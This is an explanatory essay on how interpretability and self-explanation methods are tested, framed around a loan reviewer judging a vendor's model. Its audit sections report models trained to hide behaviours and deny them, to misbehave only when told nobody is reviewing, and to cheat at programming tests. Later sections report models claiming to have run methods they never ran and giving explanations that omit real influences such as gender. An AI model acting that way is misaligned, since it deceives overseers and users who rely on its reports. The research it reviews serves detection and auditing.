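Bastings and colleagues used their clean models only to check that the planting had worked, so their scores measure power but not false positives. They also knew which words to look for, which a model risk reviewer usually doesn't. The reviewer may suspect place names, but the problem could be the applicant's trade, the time stamp on a pasted email, or something nobody has thought of.

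Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this case on image models, also older ones. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as X-rays of children's hands. To check whether a model had learned to rely on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and measured how often the model switched to the class with the planted cue. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

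They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using an index of visual similarity on which two random images score close to zero. For the models that judged bone age, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when the model ignored a tag in the image. On dog photographs the gap nearly disappeared, and the plain gradient map matched the ideal map more closely for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A reviewer who saw such a map would wrongly conclude that the normal model used the tag.

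The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a map of an image without the tag can't point to the tag. If 1 per cent of loan applications mention Alderford, a random sample of 200 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none, and every highlight in such a sample could be accurate without revealing the problem. None of the attribution methods detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Clumsy English is more like the blur than the tag, since it is spread over the whole text.

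Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for deployment) to 5 (definitely would). Some saw only the model's predictions, and others saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among people who had no warning about spurious cues, the median rating of a spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of them. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. People who saw influential training examples also gave the normal model a median of 3, so their ratings did not distinguish it from the spurious one. Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept activation gave the spurious model a median of 2. This method measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

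A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues after all, and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation. Even if it is right about some methods, the vendor would have to show that its own method is one of them.

### A method that flags nearly everything

The normal models in that experiment are used to measure the false positive rate, which a detection rate leaves out. Suppose the vendor builds 20 copies of its model with Alderford planted as a cause of referral. It also builds 20 clean copies with the same extra training, except that applications mentioning Alderford are as likely to be approved as referred. Unlike the random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, these clean copies have learned the task and lack only the planted cause. The software flags a copy if it ranks "Alderford"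 among the top three words in most of the applications that contain it.

| | Cause planted | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The power is 18/20, or 0.90, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that its software finds the cause in 90 per cent of affected models. The false-positive rate is 15/20, or 0.75. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that the model relies on the name by

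$$\frac{0.90}{0.75} = 1.2$$

which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 55 per cent. The software may simply shade unusual names. A blank result is more informative here, since it multiplies the odds by $0.10/0.25 = 0.4$ and lowers 50 per cent to 29 per cent.

A second product flags only 12 of the 20 affected copies and 1 of the 20 clean ones. It misses far more affected copies than the first, but its flag multiplies the odds that a copy is affected by $0.60/0.05 = 12$, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 92 per cent. Twenty copies of each kind give only rough rates, and one more false alarm would halve that multiplier to 6. Even so, the reviewer would learn much more from a flag by the second product than from one by the first.

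### Planted triggers and rules in language models

Newer work applies the same idea to generative models and their internal parts. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), the planted cause is a trigger that makes a language model switch to French. The researchers scored features from sparse autoencoders by multiplying each feature's activity by a gradient, which approximates the effect of switching the feature off. In the late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped produce French words, even though intervening on it did not control the switch. The score correctly showed that the feature took part in the output, but it would have misled anyone who used it to locate the trigger.

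*Pando* (2026) plants whole decision rules. The researchers draw a small decision tree, train a language model to follow it, and ask an agent (a second model working step by step) to predict the first model's decisions on new inputs. The agent sees some of the model's past decisions and, in some conditions, the output of an interpretability tool for the same cases. Because the researchers know the tree, they can also check whether a tool gives high scores specifically to the fields that decide the outcome or to any field in the input.

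*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a broader benchmark that covers four tasks and five models. One part tests whether methods can find the components that perform a task, and another tests whether they can find where the model represents a particular variable, such as an intermediate result. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, the second part is scored by changing the supposed representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This checks a proposed mechanism by intervention, so it is closer to a deletion test than to a comparison with a planted answer. A supervised method did best at finding variables, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw neurons. However, a supervised method must be told which variable to look for, and a reviewer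 doesn't have that information when the cause is unknown.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the auditor knows that something may be wrong with a model but not what. In the largest such exercise, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all 56 versions not to confess to it.

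The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. These were the overall success rates:

| What the auditor had | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and generated prompts for plain-text continuation | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated prompts for writing the user's side | 53.2% |
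| Chat and a set of transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. On average, the five tools that did use internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest document-trained models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the models trained more strongly against confessing. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

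Without the chat-only row, a vendor could present 30.9 per cent as a success for its tool, even though the auditor did better without the tool. The comparison also has to cover individual cases. On one model, sparse autoencoders raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but prompting tools reached 15. A tool can also produce the right evidence without improving the audit. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent never worked out what they meant.

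All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false positives. An auditor with ten guesses who always listed common faults would sometimes be right without examining the model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the original Llama model also has quirks, which an auditor may report instead of the planted behaviour.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) does include clean counterparts. They trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review the response, and five controls to behave well regardless. Ten standard prompting attacks drew misbehaviour from both groups at indistinguishable rates. The researchers then trained a small, random share of each model's adjustable weights on open examples of the bad behaviour. When that share was 5 per cent, every model that already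 had the behaviour picked it up more strongly than its control.

This is a test for a behaviour, not an attribution, and it doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. It also needs examples of the fault, so the auditor must already suspect it. The auditor would also have to choose the share of weights before knowing the answer, and the best share varies: most behaviours separated best at 3 to 10 per cent, but laziness did so at 10 to 50 per cent. Kane and colleagues say they have not established false-positive or false-negative rates, and five pairs are too few to do so.

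The closest case to the bank's comes from medicine. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in a language model that answers clinical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment because the patient is young, and choosing a low dose because the patient is Asian. They audited 163 such models with an agent that could question the model and, in some conditions, use tools that read or change its internal activity. All three tools helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Auditors without tools did much better when the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning, so part of their apparent skill came from reading it there.

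### From planted causes to learned ones

Alderford may be easier to find than whatever the vendor's model relies on, because it is a single word planted in a short burst of training, whereas the vendor's model learned from real applications. *Pando* draws the usual conclusion that a method which struggles under such favourable conditions is unlikely to manage the real task. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a method, but a method that passes may still fail on harder cases.

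The formula from the earlier calculation shows where this matters most. Suppose software has a power of 0.90 on planted causes and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and the reviewer starts at 50 per cent. If its power on learned causes is really 0.30, with the same false-positive rate, the conclusions change as follows:

| Result on the vendor's model | Probability of a problem if power is 0.90 | If power is 0.30 |
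|---|---|---|
| Flag | 95% | 86% |
| No flag | 10% | 42% |

A flag is strong evidence of a fault in either case, but the absence of a flag goes from reassuring to almost no evidence at all. A vendor who uses a planted-cause test to argue that its model has no fault therefore depends much more on the test results transferring to that model than a critic who uses the same software to report a fault.

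*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that how easily a planted cause can be detected depends on how it was planted. The study built 61 small language models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. Training was adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still succeeded on some and did badly on others. The tools often had more trouble with models that acquired the quirk during an ordinary stage of training than with models that were given it afterwards. They generally had much more trouble still with models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. No training method was consistently easiest across quirks, tools and models, so the results don't give vendors a simple correction to apply to their scores.

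Planted causes are not always the easy case, though, because crude training can damage a model, and the damage may make a method fail. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a gentler procedure. Where retraining restored more of a model's general knowledge and conversational ability, one tool that reads words from internal activity also tended to recover the planted rule better. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't hold everywhere. Among the models with the gender bias, the tool recovered less from those that were better at conversation. Still, a vendor whose software fails a planted-cause test could fairly ask whether training had damaged the test model.

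Wang and colleagues propose checks that would answer this before anyone runs the explanation method. For Alderford, the copy should refer applications that mention the name and treat the same applications normally without it. It should be about as accurate as the original on everything else, and its writing and internal activity should not differ from the original's in ways that give the planting away. They also suggest a repair, which is to average the altered weights with the original ones:

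$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

In a model with the age bias, setting $q = 0.8$ left the bias as strong as before, and lower values weakened it. Moving the weights towards the original ones restored much of the lost medical accuracy.

Another way to narrow the gap is to test a method on faults that arose naturally and were already found by other means. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training on 5 per cent of the adjustable weights, the model reached 64 per cent of the level that full training produced for the false claims about code, and zero for the other two behaviours. The test covered only one model and three behaviours, and the search could have missed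 something. But nobody planted the fault, so the result doesn't depend on how well a planted cause imitates a learned one.

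## Tests of explanations that models write themselves

Instead of supplying a highlight, the vendor could ask the model why it referred the baker. Suppose the model writes, "I referred this application because the business missed two payments in March and mentions no cash reserves." This is a self-explanation, an account of an output written by the model that produced it. It reads like an underwriter's file note, but the model produced it the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that its stated reasons are the ones that led to "refer".

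As it stands, the note is hard to refute. If the reviewer deletes the missed payments and the model still outputs "refer", the vendor can reply that the lack of reserves was enough on its own. To make the note testable, the vendor has to say beforehand which change to the application would alter the output. For example, the vendor could predict that the model would approve the same text with "made all payments" in place of "missed two payments". The note doesn't mention the bakery, the town or the grammar, which also implies that changing those should make little difference.

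Checking an explanation against the credit application does not test whether it is faithful, because an explanation with correct facts and sound logic could still omit the real reason. Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, had three small language models classify cases from a German credit dataset and explain their answers. Depending on the model and the type of case, 16 to 32 per cent of the explanations contained a factual error, and 52 to 82 per cent had faulty logic, such as counting a negative attribute in the applicant's favour.

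### Hints, edits and damaged reasoning

A hint test checks whether a model's explanation mentions a reason that the tester planted. The tester asks the model a question, adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, and asks again. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023 and found explanations that left out the influence of various biases. In 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

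The tester has to confirm that the hint affected the answer, because a model can also get a question wrong without a misleading hint. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show a model 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model gets the last question wrong, they remove the square and ask again. They count the model as influenced only if the answer changes.

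An explanation that omits an influential hint is clearly unfaithful, but one that mentions the hint may still leave out other causes. A model that mentions every odd feature of its input would pass this test every time, so the tester should also count how often explanations attribute the answer to a hint that did not change it.

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because newer models follow the hint less often and leave fewer explanations to check. If the number of questions on which a model follows the hint falls from 300 in 1,000 to ten, each explanation changes the disclosure rate by ten percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning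 was faithful.

Counterfactual edits can test an explanation without a misleading hint. In the version Atanasova and colleagues published in 2023, the tester inserts a word into the input and looks for cases where the answer changes. The explanation of the new answer should then mention the new word. If adding "rural" before "bakery" changes the answer from "approve" to "refer", the explanation should mention the location. Matton, Ness and colleagues point out in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) that this tests the explanation of the edited question, which may be more or less faithful than the explanation of the original. Random insertions can also produce text that no applicant would write.

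Lanham and colleagues' 2023 tests apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The tester cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake, then has the model answer from the altered version. If the model's reasoning about the baker now contains "no missed payments" and the model still answers "refer", the written reasoning may have had no effect on the answer. But the model may also have reread the application and ignored the mistake. If the answer does change, the reasoning affected it. Even then, an unstated factor, such as the town, may have led the model to focus on the arrears.

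### Comparing what explanations cite with what matters

*Walk the Talk?* uses one scale to measure both what explanations cite and what they omit. In its opening example, GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, chooses between two applicants for a nursing job. Over 100 trials the model preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85 per cent of cases, age in 62 per cent and gender in none. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

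To do this systematically, Matton and colleagues have a second language model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collect 50 responses to each version. The causal effect of concept $C$ in question $x$ is the average change in the distribution of answers:

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\ \|\ P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

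Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, $c'$ is one of them, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The explanation-implied effect, $EE$, is the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between $CE$ and $EE$ across the concepts in a question. A single question has few concepts, so a statistical model pools information across questions.

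In one test question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The rich man double-checks the oven temperature while the other asks for help with measurements. The question is who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
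| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which hardly mattered, and never their wealth, which mattered most. The three pairs of numbers have a correlation of −0.50, and pooling changes the reported score to −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations also almost never cited wealth, so a reviewer could not detect the omission from that score alone.

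Both models nearly always answered that the question could not be settled, and their explanations cited its ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanations left out the influence of safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgements about social groups. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was described as rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him, and its explanations left out that bias too.

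On 30 such questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90 per cent intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for the highest score, 0.24 to 0.86 for the lowest), so the order of the models is uncertain. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. In one question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

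The second language model sometimes makes mistakes when it rewrites questions, and the method can mishandle correlated concepts. It also tests only the concepts on its list. For the baker, the list would probably include the arrears and the flood, but a model asked to list what an application is about might leave out clumsy English, in which case the reviewer would have to add it.

### Self-reported scores on matched records

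Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked models for attributions instead of prose. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, as when a bank merges customer files. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B judged pairs of records from ten datasets. Each model also had to score the importance of every field or word and propose a change to the records that would reverse its answer.

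The researchers prompted each model with a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples. Stable explanations should rank the fields in much the same order each time. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. Rankings of whole fields were also often almost uncorrelated with rankings built from the scores of the words in those fields.

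The study measured faithfulness by removing growing shares of the top-scored fields or words, from 10 to 90 per cent, and plotting the model's accuracy (as an F1 score). If the scores are right, accuracy should collapse early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Self-explanations had areas between 0.13 and 0.32, while LEMON and CERTA, two attribution methods designed for entity resolution, stayed below 0.1. The study gives no figure for random removal, so it shows that the self-explanations did worse than these methods but not whether, or by how much, they beat chance. LEMON also has an advantage on a removal test, because it computes its scores by masking or replacing fields.

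The proposed changes give a more direct test, because each comes with a specific predicted answer. Given records for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, a model might propose that changing "D850" to "D750" would turn "no match" into "match", and the researchers could make the change and ask again. When the models proposed changes to whole fields, between 63 and 81 per cent of the changes worked, so the models mispredicted their own answers in 19 to 37 per cent of cases. CERTA's proposals always worked, but CERTA finds them by changing fields until the answer flips, so the test mostly repeats its search.

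Teofili and colleagues also compared the two kinds of self-explanation and found that, on average, at most 5 per cent of the words a model proposed to change were among those it had scored highest. For the same comparison on whole fields, the paper's text and table differ on which model was most consistent.

Finally, they asked each model how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME and gave the formulas, but some responses called the values "illustrative placeholders". Llama named a different procedure from one record to the next. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. None of the models had run a formal attribution method. A bank that receives scores and a description of the method from a model therefore can't assume that the method was run.

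The self-explanations were still useful as hints. The researchers' method, Ellmer, collects the features that a model scores highest under the three prompts and runs LEMON or CERTA mainly on those. With CERTA, it came within about 0.01 of the full method's faithfulness on average, with much less computation. The search over fields starts with half of them, so that result is only weak evidence of how good the hints were, whereas the search over words starts with only five.

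### Helping a reader predict the model

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do on similar inputs, a property called simulatability. Some earlier tests measured only how well readers predicted with the explanation in hand. That isn't enough, because a reader may already do well from the original answer alone. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

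$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If readers correctly predict 80 per cent of a model's answers without its explanations and 86 per cent with them, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.30. A negative value means the explanations misled readers.

Five language models were the readers, and they predicted the answers of 18 others, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing results. Most pairs were real records that differed in one or two features, so the changes were more natural than randomly inserted words.

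Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent with explanations.

To test whether a plausible explanation from any source would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference is small. For GPT-5 models the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with borrowed ones, and in every family the borrowed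 explanations produced at least 88 per cent of the gain. A model with no access to the workings of the one it was explaining could therefore provide most of what helped the readers.

Some explanations made prediction worse, and about 6 to 15 per cent, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It kept the car going straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

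### How the findings fit together

These studies agree more than their titles suggest. *Walk the Talk?* found positive average scores, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found less than half of the possible improvement. The gain in the second study was only 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas, against 42.8 per cent on diabetes, which fits the first study's evidence that explanations can hide the influence of social identity. The models in the two studies are also at least a generation apart, so some of the difference in results may reflect progress.

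The rest comes from what each study measures. Suppose the vendor's model relies on both arrears and the town, but its explanations mention only arrears. A reader predicts its answers to 100 altered applications, of which 90 change the repayment history and ten change only the town. The reader gets 70 of the 90 right without explanations and 85 with them, but none of the ten right in either case. The gain is $(0.85 - 0.70)/(1 - 0.70)$, or 50 per cent, higher than any of the 18 models achieved. Yet the explanations omit the town's influence, which a test in the style of *Walk the Talk?* would reveal because it assesses the town separately.

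The entity-resolution study involves a harder task. A model may be able to help a reader by writing that arrears matter, yet be unable to rank 27 words by their effect on its answer. The sentence can still be useful if the ranking is wrong, but its usefulness is not a reason to rely on the ranking.

To a lender, the town could matter more than the other 90 cases combined. Mayne and colleagues say that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open how their results would change if a model had a reason to misreport its reasoning.

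### Turning activations into text

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, and several methods try to translate them into words without asking the model for its reasons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present Anthropic's version. It uses two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a passage of English, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that passage alone, giving $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for a close match, reported as

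$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where FVE stands for fraction of variance explained and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Suppose the vendor applies this to the baker's text and gets "writer seems to be a non-native speaker, possible credit risk". A good reconstruction doesn't show that this description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, much as a file number can identify a loan without describing the borrower. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev that is consistent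 with this argument. Descriptions from a similar system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple classifiers trained on the activations sorted them into categories better than the descriptions did.

Training results support the same conclusion. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures of usefulness improved early in training. Some, including how often the text revealed a book's historical period, later declined while reconstruction kept improving. They note that the verbalizer could satisfy the training objective by repeating the original input word for word.

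Statements about the input are the easiest to refute because anyone can check them. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic's system was right about general topics roughly 64 per cent of the time and about specific details such as quotations or numbers 24 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and they recommend relying on themes that recur across neighbouring words. Bazzani and Mossing raised accuracy substantially by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, but doing this throughout a long training run made the text vague and full of hedges. Such text contains fewer errors partly because it makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

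Checking the input can't settle whether the model has guessed that the writer is a non-native speaker. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. The paper doesn't assess whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute, so a claim could meet this standard and still concern information that the model never used.

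Intervention tests whether the model uses the information in an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references to mouse references in the generated description of the model's activation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. Either experiment could have failed, and the random-vector control shows that the effect in the second did not come merely from disturbing the model.

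An explanation can also fail by not revealing a secret that researchers planted in the model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They verbalized the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models. In a harder benchmark, an agent had to find the root cause of a planted misalignment without seeing the training data. The Decoder reports that the agent succeeded 12 per cent of the time with Anthropic's method and almost never with other tools.

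### Success without the internals

Even a correct description may add nothing to what the reviewer could learn by reading the application. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The benchmark questions are about facts related to something named in the input, such as a country's currency. For comparison, the researchers gave the same kind of model only the input text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 0.64 for both LIT and the text alone, and 0.38 for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, it was 0.68 for the text alone, 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

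Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. Success on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method has extracted the target model's knowledge, because the verbalizer could recover the question and answer it from its own knowledge. In a further experiment, the verbalizer had knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often reported that knowledge as the target's.

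A verbalizer can also do better on its own activations than on another model's without introspecting. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy fell to 0.20 or less on every task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage follows from the architecture, since a model already works in its own internal representations and any other model needs them translated.

The same question applies to Anthropic's newer method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on the evaluations they used to track training. Bazzani and Mossing looked for cases where it would not. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essayist's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the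 text itself. This suggests that the activations held information the model could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the text alone. In the baker's case, the reviewer could give the application to a strong model and ask whether the writer seems to be a native speaker. If its answer matches the activation description, the reviewer has learned nothing from the description about the vendor's model in particular.

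The reviewer most wants to know whether correcting the grammar would change the recommendation, and the evidence is weakest on this question. Bazzani and Mossing's improved system was no better than the original at showing whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, for predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of these methods did better than a predictor that saw only the transcript.

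## Whether faithfulness scores can tell good from bad

Faithfulness scores need testing too. If the vendor reports a comprehensiveness of 0.35, the reviewer has to know how often an unfaithful highlight would score at least as high. Comparing different scores may not help, because they often conflict. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) ran four attribution methods on a one-line film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked the results by sufficiency, and then by the share of top-scored words they had to delete before the model's answer changed. Leave-one-out came first and LIME last by sufficiency, but the two swapped places under the other score.

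### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues therefore set out to grade the scores. Let $u$ and $v$ be two explanations of the same output. Write $u \succ v$ if $u$ is more faithful, and $u \succ_F v$ if the score $F$ ranks $u$ higher. The diagnosticity of $F$ is the probability that it ranks such a pair correctly:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

To estimate this probability, we need pairs of attributions where we know which one is more faithful, but nobody knows the correct attribution for a trained model. Chan and colleagues therefore took one attribution in each pair from a real method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and made the other by giving every word a random number between 0 and 1. The random numbers are unfaithful by construction because they don't depend on the model. The real attribution only has to be more faithful than these, even if it isn't correct.

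The test used 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two older kinds of model. Comprehensiveness did best, with an average diagnosticity of 0.77 on BERT and 0.76 on the other model, and sufficiency was close behind. A yes-or-no score, based only on whether deleting the top word changes the answer, got 0.08 and 0.10. Guessing would give 0.5. The yes-or-no score fell below that mainly because ties count as misses, and both explanations usually get the same mark because deleting one word seldom changes the answer.

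A diagnosticity of 0.77 is low for judging a single highlight, because random shading would score at least as well in nearly a quarter of cases. Averages are more reliable. If errors on different applications were independent, the better of two methods would almost certainly win most of 200 comparisons. But if a score ranks most pairs wrongly, a larger sample makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

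Random numbers are also an easy comparison, as random words were in the deletion tests, so a score that separates real attributions from noise may still miss other unfaithful highlights. The test also assumes that real methods are more faithful than noise. Chan and colleagues prove that if a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is the wrong way round, the estimate can be off by at most $\varepsilon$, but they only argue that $\varepsilon$ is small. *ICE* gives some reason to doubt that it is. In 18 of its 56 English set-ups with deletion, the attribution scored below random, mostly because gradient methods gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. But that result comes from a deletion score, so it can't settle whether deletion scores are reliable.

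A good result in one study does not guarantee a good result elsewhere. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found an average diagnosticity of only 0.39 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness, and 0.53 for a version that blanks out parts of each word's representation. Ties could explain some of the shortfall, but a reviewer could not assume that the figure of 0.77 holds for a different model and task.

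### Two models, one answer, different reasons

Testing a faithfulness score on self-explanations requires a different kind of unfaithful explanation for comparison. A list of random numbers still looks like an attribution, but random words are gibberish, and a score that marked them down might only be detecting gibberish. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead uses a fluent explanation that belongs to a different model.

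For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", for example, the researchers edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, and the reverse is true of the explanation that cites London. In the main experiments, the edit is a new fact placed at the start of the prompt, and the researchers supply explanations that mention this fact instead of relying on the model to mention it.

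Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the score ranks the matching explanation higher:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(e,\,e') \in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[F_M(e) > F_M(e')\big]$$

$M$ is one of the edited models, $e$ is the explanation that fits its edit, $e'$ is the explanation that fits the other model's edit, and $Z$ is the set of pairs. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie again counts as a miss.

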